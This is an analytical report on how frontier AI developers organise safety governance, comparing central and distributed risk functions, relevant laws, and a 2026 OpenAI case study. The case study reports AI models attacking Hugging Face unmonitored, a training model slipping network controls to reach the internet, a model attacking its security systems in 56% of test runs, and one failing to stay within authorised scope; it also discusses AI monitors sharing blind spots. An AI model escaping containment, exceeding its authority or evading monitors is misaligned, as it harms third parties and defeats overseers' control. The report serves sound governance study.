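# Centralised and distributed safety governance at frontier AI developers

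## Two ways to organise safety work, and why they are hard to compare

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. Their newest models pose a few risks to people who aren't their customers. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, break into the computers that run a power grid, or act outside its developer's control. Someone at the company has to assess how close a new model comes to doing any of this, build protections, and decide whether to release it. Some companies route this work through one unit and a fixed procedure, some spread it across their research, product and security teams, and most do some of each.

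The main public evidence of this work is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models. Developers use different names for it, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first framework appeared in September 2023, and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish one. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stated safeguards once a model reaches them. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a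 model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve documents and some form of accountability in all twelve. That unanimity is less informative than it looks. The accountability heading takes in any stated intention to set up internal or external oversight, so a company can earn the mark without telling anyone who judges a risk or whom that person reports to. (Other groups score the frameworks more finely.)

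### One release, followed twice

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is clearly better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software. The product managers want to start selling it in six weeks. Two weeks before launch, an engineering team adds a feature that lets the model run the code it writes on a remote machine.

This company could have a formal risk process, a written procedure for how staff identify risks, measure them against thresholds, report them and decide on them. It could also have a central risk function, one unit that coordinates all the risk work and can see all of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides such a process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and the release goes through these stages in order. Before any test, the unit decides how much risk would be too much.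 Its staff list the ways an attacker could use the model, and testers measure how well it breaks into practice networks. The risk owner, the named person who answers for cyber risk, finds that the scores cross the threshold and asks for stronger safeguards. At the release review, the step at which someone can approve, delay or stop deployment, an executive reads the report and approves deployment. Engineers then add the new feature, but the scores in the report describe a model that could not run code. Whether anyone repeats the tests depends on whether the procedure counts the feature as a change worth retesting, and on whether the engineers mention it.

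The same model could instead be developed at a company that relies on distributed safety work, where research, product, security and policy teams each own part of the job. Researchers train the model to refuse requests for attack code. The product team filters its output, the security team watches customers' accounts for suspicious use, and the policy team decides which customers get access. The engineers who add the feature understand what it can do that same afternoon, and they can isolate the remote machine before any paperwork is done. But they don't know that the product team's filter checks only chat text. The product team assumes the security team is watching the code, while the security team assumes the filter catches it. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, lists as one cause of gaps in risk coverage that two teams each wrongly assume the other is handling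 the risk.

Both companies in this example employ competent people, and either could do well. But their arrangements fail in different places, so a reviewer who looked only for the weakness of one would miss the weakness of the other.

### Centralised, formal, layered

Centralisation and formality are separate properties of safety governance. In the passage of Amazon's framework that METR quotes, once a model crosses a threshold "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards." This written rule puts the duty on the people who build the model, so on this point Amazon's arrangement is formal and distributed. OpenAI's framework gives the approval of its threat models (the accounts of how harm could come about) to a single internal body, which is formal and central. A small company where a founder and one trusted safety lead settle every release in conversation, with nothing written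 down, would be informal but central, because those two people see everything.

The distinction matters because people often name one property when they mean the other. An engineer who complains about the central safety unit may object to the forms, and would object just as much if her own team had to fill them in. An executive who praises the company's rigorous process may be thinking of two good people who would be hard to replace.

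"Multi-layered" has a similar problem, since it can mean that many teams work on safety or that many technical safeguards stand between a user and a harmful result. Technical layers are protections in series, such as model training, filters, monitoring and access limits, each meant to catch what the others miss. One team could build all four, or several teams could work on a single filter. Someone who wants many layers can also want a strong central overseer. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, recommends that regulators mandate reporting mechanisms, independent oversight and multi-layered risk mitigation together. Between 62% and 87% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits of models before deployment would be effective.

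### Four questions

Since the labels are so loose, it is better to put the same four questions to every company.

1. Is there a written process?
2. Does one unit see the whole picture?
3. Is that unit independent of those who build and ship? Independence here means that the people who judge a risk report to someone other than the people who build or sell the model.
4. How many separate safeguards stand behind it?

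For the imaginary company with the central unit, the answers so far are yes, yes, unknown and unknown. The unit could report to the head of product, in which case its signature would mean less. For the distributed company, the answers are perhaps, no, no and four.

Outsiders can usually find out from a company's website whether it has a written safety process, though the document shows only what the company planned, not what its staff did. Reporting lines are much harder to see, and companies change them often. Safeguards are easy to count, but it is hard to tell whether they are separate from one another, which matters more than how many there are.

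### The three lines model

The three lines model, a standard way to divide this work in other industries, splits it between those who run the activity, those who advise and challenge them, and internal auditors. Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out how an AI company could use it.

The first line makes the product and manages its risks. In an AI company, this line consists of research leads and product managers, and an executive such as the chief technology officer is ultimately responsible. The second line provides expertise that the first line lacks, and also monitors and challenges it. A chief risk officer would normally head the second line. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the first two and reports directly to the board. Directors need this because most of them work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives choose to tell them.

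Distributed safety work is nearly all first-line work. A central risk function looks like a second line, at least while it advises and challenges. Schuett puts a legal team in the second line if it only gives advice, and in the first if it is responsible for making the company comply. By the same test, a safety unit that can approve or block a release starts to look partly responsible for the decision, so somebody else has to check it. A stronger central unit therefore arguably makes the auditors more necessary, though companies tend to present it as making them less so.

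Neither arrangement provides those auditors. In 2023, Schuett found from public information that medium-sized AI laboratories usually had no internal audit team, and that the big technology companies had one which often neglected the risks of AI to society. He also observed that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management, so a company might employ dozens of safety researchers and still have nobody doing the work of the second line.

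Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, although it is widely used. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, which he cites, 75% reported that their organisation followed it. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceptions of risk rather than risk itself.

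Critics of the model point out that the builders are rewarded for profit, and that the advisers often sit too close to the builders, lack the skill to challenge them, and may not notice that they see only what the builders show them. Critics also warn of false comfort. Schuett quotes the risk scholars Davies and Zhivitskaya on this point: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett accepts these as real shortcomings but answers that the model's effect depends mostly on how a company implements it. That is plausible, but it also makes the model hard to refute, since a defender can blame any failure on poor implementation.

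Research on AI companies has not filled the gap. Ziosi and colleagues argue that emerging frontier safety practices often fit badly with established risk management, and they go through the problems stage by stage. But they leave out what others call risk governance, to keep their scope manageable.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three safeguards stand between a malicious user and a harmful result: the model's trained refusals, a filter on its output, and a monitor that watches accounts. Each misses 10% of attempts. If the misses are independent, so that a failure of the filter tells you nothing about whether the monitor will fail too, then the share of attempts that gets past all three is

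0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a single cause that defeats all three at once. This is a common-cause failure. Perhaps the developers tuned all three safeguards on the same collection of known attacks, and the attacker uses a trick that the collection lacks. The shared cause covers 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of all attempts, and every one of those gets through. The remaining misses, 9% for each layer, still multiply as before:

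0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ = 0.01 + 0.000729 ≈ 0.0107, or about 1.07%.

That is almost eleven times as many successful attacks, although each safeguard still misses exactly 10%. Testing the safeguards one at a time would show no difference between the two cases.

More layers don't help much. A fourth safeguard of the same quality, with the same shared weakness, brings the figure down only to about 1.01%. If the developers instead halve the shared part, and leave each layer's overall miss rate at 10%, it falls to about 0.59%. (These numbers are illustrative and describe no real product. They also flatter the defence a little, because an attacker who can try again will go looking for the shared weakness, whereas the sum treats attempts as if they arrived at random.)

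The same reasoning applies to people. Three teams that each review a release can all fail for the same reason. If they all read one evaluation report, a mistake in the test gets past all three. If they use one automated tool to grade the model's answers, they all miss the errors it misses. If they answer to one manager who has promised a launch date, pressure on that manager can make all three reviews more lenient. When a company announces that many teams share responsibility for safety, it is therefore useful to ask whether those teams also share data, tools or a manager.

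This does not clearly favour either arrangement. A central unit can create a common cause of failure by giving every team the same incomplete list of threats. It can also find one, because someone has to compare all three safeguards to notice that they were trained on the same examples.

### The case for each side

Defenders of central units argue mainly that some dangers cannot be seen from inside any one team. In the story above, no team was responsible for the gap between the filter and the monitor, and the researchers who trained the refusals could have done flawless work for years without learning of it. A central unit can also apply the same risk threshold to every product, so that a model too risky for one part of the company doesn't reach customers through another.

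A product head also has a financial incentive not to delay a launch, because a delay means missed targets, while the harm from a launch that goes badly falls mostly on people outside the company. Schuett reports the criticism that people in this position have historically had incentives to put profit ahead of risk. A unit with its own reporting line and its own standard of success can oppose a launch without missing its own targets. If it works as intended, it also gives the board a single account of the total risk, which directors would otherwise have to piece together from several optimistic reports.

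Defenders of distributed safety work argue that the people building a system know more about its risks than central reviewers do, and can act on them earlier. A researcher who chooses the training data can leave out dangerous material months before the release review, and an engineer who designs a tool can limit what it reaches before anyone depends on it. By the time of the review, the model is already built, customers are waiting, and the easiest fixes are no longer available. Central reviewers also work from summaries, and they may lack the skill to tell when a summary is wrong. Even the three lines model gives responsibility for managing risk to the people closest to it. A central unit is also a single point of failure, since a reorganisation can quickly remove it. While it exists, everyone else may come to treat safety as that unit's job.

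Much of the disagreement is empirical. The case for a central unit is strong if gaps between teams cause most of the trouble, but weak if most of it comes from late and poorly informed review, in which case the money would do more good inside the teams. Schuett found no public data on how often such gaps cause incidents at AI companies, and he called the issue speculative. The AI incidents of 2026 now provide some cases, and there is a much longer record from banks, oil companies and spaceflight. Independence is partly a separate matter, because a company could put a safety specialist inside every product team and have each one report to someone outside it. The specialists would still know the team's work but would face less pressure from the team.

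### What the rules require

Lawmakers have so far put more effort into getting companies to write their arrangements down than into telling them which arrangement to choose.

The European Union goes furthest on internal organisation. Its AI Act binds providers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission), each signatory's framework must describe "how systemic risk responsibility is allocated" across the processes for assessing and mitigating risk. Systemic risks here include weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, signatories must also give their risk teams adequate resources, keep risk staff independent, give them incentives to estimate risk correctly,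 and let employees challenge risk decisions openly. They should also bring in independent outside evaluators for a new frontier model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined, and has to show compliance with the Act by other means. The guide gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, by contrast requires some developers to publish a framework and follow it. It applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. As Kodama and Chen explain, a company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but a company that names a responsible officer and fixes a date for each review creates more ways to break the law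 than one that promises "appropriate oversight". The statute limits this problem by listing topics that every framework must cover.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give staff who work on risk a way to report a serious danger anonymously, and to send the person who reported it monthly updates on the investigation. Employees can then raise a concern without going through a manager who doesn't want to hear it, whether the company centralises or distributes its safety work.

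New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to companies above similar size limits. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the framework must explain the company's internal governance, and the company must review it at least once a year. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists deployment decisions as another required subject. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will review the frameworks with a research centre at Binghamton University, and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. Its requirements resemble California's but add independent audits of safety compliance, according to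 The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Such an audit can show whether a company follows its procedure, but not necessarily whether the procedure is any good.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closest to the three lines model. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026; Microsoft did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. The accord's four "layers of controls and audits" are mostly organisational. Each company is to run internal controls on its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to make sure the controls work, engage an independent external auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports. The accord applies the word "independent"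 only to the external auditor or evaluator and the board committee, so a company could staff the internal team from its product group and still keep to the wording.

The accord is one page long and not binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method; the companies are to develop standards among themselves.

How long the state laws will last is uncertain. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The attempts to override them had come from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). A pending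 House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which is most of what these state laws contain. One of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed a different rule in November, under which state laws that protect more than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be preempted.

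## OpenAI's formal risk process and the 2026 reorganisation of its safety teams

OpenAI is a good first case because in 2026 it kept its written risk process but reorganised the staff who carry it out. Since late 2023, a Preparedness team had assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe, and a Safety Advisory Group had advised the company's leaders on how to respond to those assessments. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety staff under an executive who also oversees research. In August, the Financial Times reported that the Preparedness team no longer existed, which OpenAI denies. Less than three weeks after that report, the company released the first model it had classified at its highest risk level.

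### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a document that first appeared in December 2023, sets out the company's formal risk process. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that flatters its users, as a GPT-4o update did in 2025 before OpenAI withdrew it, falls well outside that definition.

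OpenAI tracks a danger most closely if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the model to cause the harm, and testers must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, new (nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories of danger qualified. Each has a High threshold, for models that make an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, for models that create a new kind of danger.

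| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
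| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model rated High needs safeguards before deployment, though for self-improvement OpenAI requires only tighter security. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, so it committed to "halt further development" of any such model until it had. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

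OpenAI studies five further dangers as "research categories", without setting thresholds for them. One is nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four concern what a model might do by itself: act alone for long periods, deliberately underperform in tests, copy itself and resist shutdown, or undermine its safeguards. OpenAI judged the risks in this group less mature or harder to measure, but most of its problems in 2026 came from them.

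### From a test score to a launch

OpenAI first decides whether the framework applies. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, agents for internal use that substantially advance what AI can do, and significant new features that make an earlier report out of date. Under the rule on new features, the imaginary company whose engineers let a model run code two weeks before launch would probably have had to test the model again. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles unclear cases, but somebody has to notice that a case is unclear and bring it to the group.

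OpenAI then runs automated evaluations, having set in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available software around it, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound. Staff send the scores to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The group weighs all the evidence together, so no single score is decisive. It can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

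If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment and the protections against each. The report also includes evidence of how well the protections work and an estimate of the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The SAG also considers other companies' models. If a rival releases something equally dangerous with weaker protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it does so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

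OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but attaches no number to the phrase, so much depends on who applies the standard. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, calls that version clearly better than the first but underspecified. It criticises the sections on safeguards for setting no level of assurance, which leaves little to hold the company to.

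The SAG applies the risk process and advises OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has final authority within the group. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI states this "for the avoidance of doubt" and adds that the group has no power to "filibuster".

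Such a clause is sensible because an advisory group that could stop a launch by failing to meet would in effect have a veto. But OpenAI's clause goes further than that reason requires, since it is not limited to cases where the SAG is stalling and does not require leadership to record why it went ahead without the group.

The board of directors oversees leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the framework gives the board itself the power to reverse a decision. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in September 2024, when OpenAI also announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer a member. Board oversight is the only stage at which the reviewers don't answer to the chief executive. But the framework does not require the committee to approve a launch beforehand, so the board could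 reverse a decision after customers already have the model.

In 2025 OpenAI had a written process and a body, the SAG, that saw every model within its scope. The SAG was not independent. In the three lines model it belonged to the second line, and the head of the first line had picked its members. Employees also had a modest check, since any of them could request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, or report a suspected breach of the framework.

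### The version written for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It sets a much lower threshold for serious risk than the Preparedness Framework does, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It sorts dangers into three tiers, and the top tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons repeat the Preparedness Framework's Critical definitions almost word for word. It also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is closely related to persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier on the ground that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory, and thinks monitoring for it after release is more useful than testing beforehand.

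OpenAI's basic rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until it has added enough protection. It also writes down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who decides. OpenAI (2026) called that framework "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the new document.

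OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level appears in its Preparedness Framework, but not in the document it designates as its framework under SB 53. California can penalise a company for breaking its published framework, so this difference might decide whether the promise is enforceable. A regulator could argue that both documents count, because OpenAI writes that together they describe its practices. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably reply that the company describes the older Preparedness Framework as covering practices that go beyond the law.

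Under the new document, the SAG, the Head of Preparedness and several other executives may propose updates to it, which the legal department manages. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI must publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. A revision of the framework's web page in September 2026 only reformatted the title and deleted a loading indicator, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), an entry in a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

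### Who did the work

OpenAI has changed its safety teams more often than its safety documents. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote at the time that safety had taken second place to products. In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Mission Alignment, a small team that promoted the company's stated purpose, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. These closures show that safety teams at OpenAI can be short-lived, but they are weak evidence about how well the company reviews releases, because none of the three teams ran those reviews.

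The Preparedness team was closer to the decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the original version of December 2023, created the SAG and gave the team duties by name, including running safety drills and helping to arrange outside audits. The 2025 version gives the team no duties by name, uses "we" for those who compile the reports, and gives safety drills a lower priority. OpenAI could therefore close the team, or keep it in name only, without contradicting its published process. Checking only whether the company had a written process would have given the same result in June 2026 as in September.

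### July and August 2026

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported on a memo to staff from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. According to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), Chen wrote that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, a new post. Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, a job that included the evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and Saachi Jain became interim head. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

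The memo became public the day before OpenAI's models began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The merger was therefore not a response to the attack. The reorganisation was also only days old, so it is hard to blame for the attack.

The second change became public on 17 August, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) repeated the report for The Next Web in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and added OpenAI's denial the following day. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

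The two accounts overlap a great deal. In both, one senior person is responsible for biological risk and another for cyber risk. The spokesperson named a third subject, AI self-improvement, and said that all the leads report to Jain, described in the statement as the head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether the people doing this work still form a team. According to Constantin's article, the company's reason for the change was to streamline before a stock-market listing. The spokesperson's quoted reply did not address this.

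OpenAI and the Financial Times may both be giving honest accounts but using "team" differently. OpenAI still has a team in the sense of people with the same boss, but the Financial Times may be right that it no longer has a group working through the same problems together under a leader with no other job. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention the Head of Preparedness, a post the company had kept in July.

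Safety depends on whether anyone considers the three subjects together. Constantin concluded that "no single team now holds the whole picture." OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does, but she also has a safety department to run. The SAG does too, though mostly through reports that others write. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as "internal safety leaders". OpenAI's frameworks do not name the members, but if they include the subject leads, some members review reports they helped write.

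The Preparedness Framework gives an example of a danger that spans more than one subject. A model with High cyber ability that can also act alone for long periods could get past the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to keep track of all the other risks. The cyber lead would be responsible for the cyber ability, but acting alone is a research category, and the spokesperson's list covered only the three tracked categories. Someone at OpenAI may well be responsible for it, but outsiders cannot tell who.

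### Integration or independence

Chen called the merger vital because it would give safety engineers a say much earlier in core model development, product design and launch decisions, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report on the memo in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.

Events in the following weeks partly supported his view. The Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI's research systems, long before any release review would have looked at the model behind it, so even a perfect review could have missed the attack. OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

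When OpenAI tightened its rules in August, researchers had to stop their experiments until they met the new standard. Glaese said they would have to wait until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. She could give that order herself because she had authority over research as well as safety.

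Those who favour independence would worry about the same reporting line because Glaese answers for both research and safety. When the two conflict, she can settle the matter herself without anyone above her learning of the conflict. A separate head of safety might lose most such arguments, but the chief executive would hear them and know what the company was risking.

The problem also affects measurement. A Critical rating stops training runs, and the people who propose the rating now report, through Jain, to the executive whose runs would stop. Nearly every step of the process depends on judgement, so a small bias could have a large effect even if everyone is honest. For instance, a lead who expects a fight over a Critical rating might ask for another month of tests first.

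A dispute in July concerned such a judgement. Two outside groups argued that the model behind the Hugging Face attack had already reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). A lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog, pointed out that the model had worked alone for a weekend and had linked several attacks on previously unknown flaws. He thought this met the definition on a plain reading.

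OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. Its later post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had rated High. But the threshold depends on what a model can do, so comparable scale doesn't settle whether the research model met it. Johnson's reading isn't conclusive either, because the definition refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, and one successful campaign might not be enough. An independent assessor would have been useful here, since OpenAI had an obvious interest in the answer.

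Chen's argument, as reported, is a reason for safety staff to work close to the research, but not for them to report to the person in charge of it. Specialists can be involved earlier by working inside a team while reporting to someone outside it.

### The Astra decision

The new arrangement faced its first big test almost at once. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

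OpenAI went further on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The new monitoring required computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the models being monitored.

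OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system.

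The same post also declared the model safe enough to release, and OpenAI released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers due to follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems. It acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

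OpenAI had committed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it halted only part of the work on Astra. On 18 August some training and testing was continuing under the new controls, while a significant number of other jobs waited. Read strictly, the commitment required all development to stop until the new standard was ready. OpenAI could reply that it wrote the controls first and let only compliant work continue, and that it did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on a gap in the framework, which has no rule for the period when a company only suspects that it has a Critical model.

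OpenAI had also expected to revise its Preparedness Framework before reaching this point, but it published no revised version before the launch. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was in progress. On 29 September the company published guidelines for reinforcement learning and was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The announcements from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page include new rules for how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

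OpenAI arguably broke no promise, because it had only stated an expectation. But the framework it used in September had been written for models below the Critical level. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI set two general requirements for safeguards against Critical cyber risk. They must robustly stop malicious users, and they must quickly detect and contain a model that acts without permission. In the same post, OpenAI applied its own standard and announced that Astra had passed.

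Astra had several layers of safeguards. It refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusals were backed by automated filters, later detection of misuse, and limits on who could use the strongest functions. Separate monitors checked for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself and could stop a task.

It is harder to judge how separate these layers are. AI models do much of the monitoring, and Axios noted that other models also had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. If the supervising and monitoring models miss the same kinds of problem, unwanted behaviour could survive training and then go undetected in use.

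OpenAI's most striking result should be read with similar caution. After the Hugging Face attack, its staff built a test to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual protections, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That is a real improvement, but the staff modelled the test on the one failure OpenAI had just suffered, so the result is less informative about other kinds of failure.

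The SAG's role is also unclear. None of the three posts on Astra between 7 August and 1 September mentions the group or gives its recommendation. The posts use "we", which shows that OpenAI made the decision but not whether the advisers agreed with it or were consulted.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave its own account of holding the model back in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November. The post also describes a safety review at each stage of a model's life, with roles for the board's committee and the SAG, which had therefore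 survived the reorganisation.

The best evidence for the new arrangement is that OpenAI, after putting safety under research, found a fault in a flagship model and did not sell it. A capability threshold would not have caught the fault, which concerned how the model behaved rather than how much it could do. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the first Astra for staying within its authorised scope. Its successor did badly in this respect, which suggests that the tests can distinguish a better model from a worse one and that somebody with influence took the result seriously.

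Seeing one unsafe model stopped is limited evidence that a review is strong, because weak reviews also stop some. Suppose that a strong review stops nine unsafe models in ten and a weak one stops five in ten. An observer who starts out undecided between the two, and then sees one unsafe model stopped, should put the odds that the review is strong at 9 to 5, a probability of about 64%. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones give a modest shift. Unsafe models that a weak review lets through would be more informative, but outsiders learn of those late or never.

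OpenAI also had other reasons to stop. On 20 September a model in training had got past network controls and reached the internet. OpenAI responded by halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post. With the press watching, a company in that position might have held back a doubtful model however its teams were organised. OpenAI itself has been careful about naming causes. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

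OpenAI also gave up less by stopping this model than it would have by stopping the first Astra. By late September it was already selling the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and it later released others from the new series. It published a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and its website also lists a GPT-6.1 Sol. A safety team that reports to research faces a harder test when the model has no substitute and a competitor is ahead. Astra in August was closer to that situation, and OpenAI delayed it by some weeks, then gave it a restricted release.

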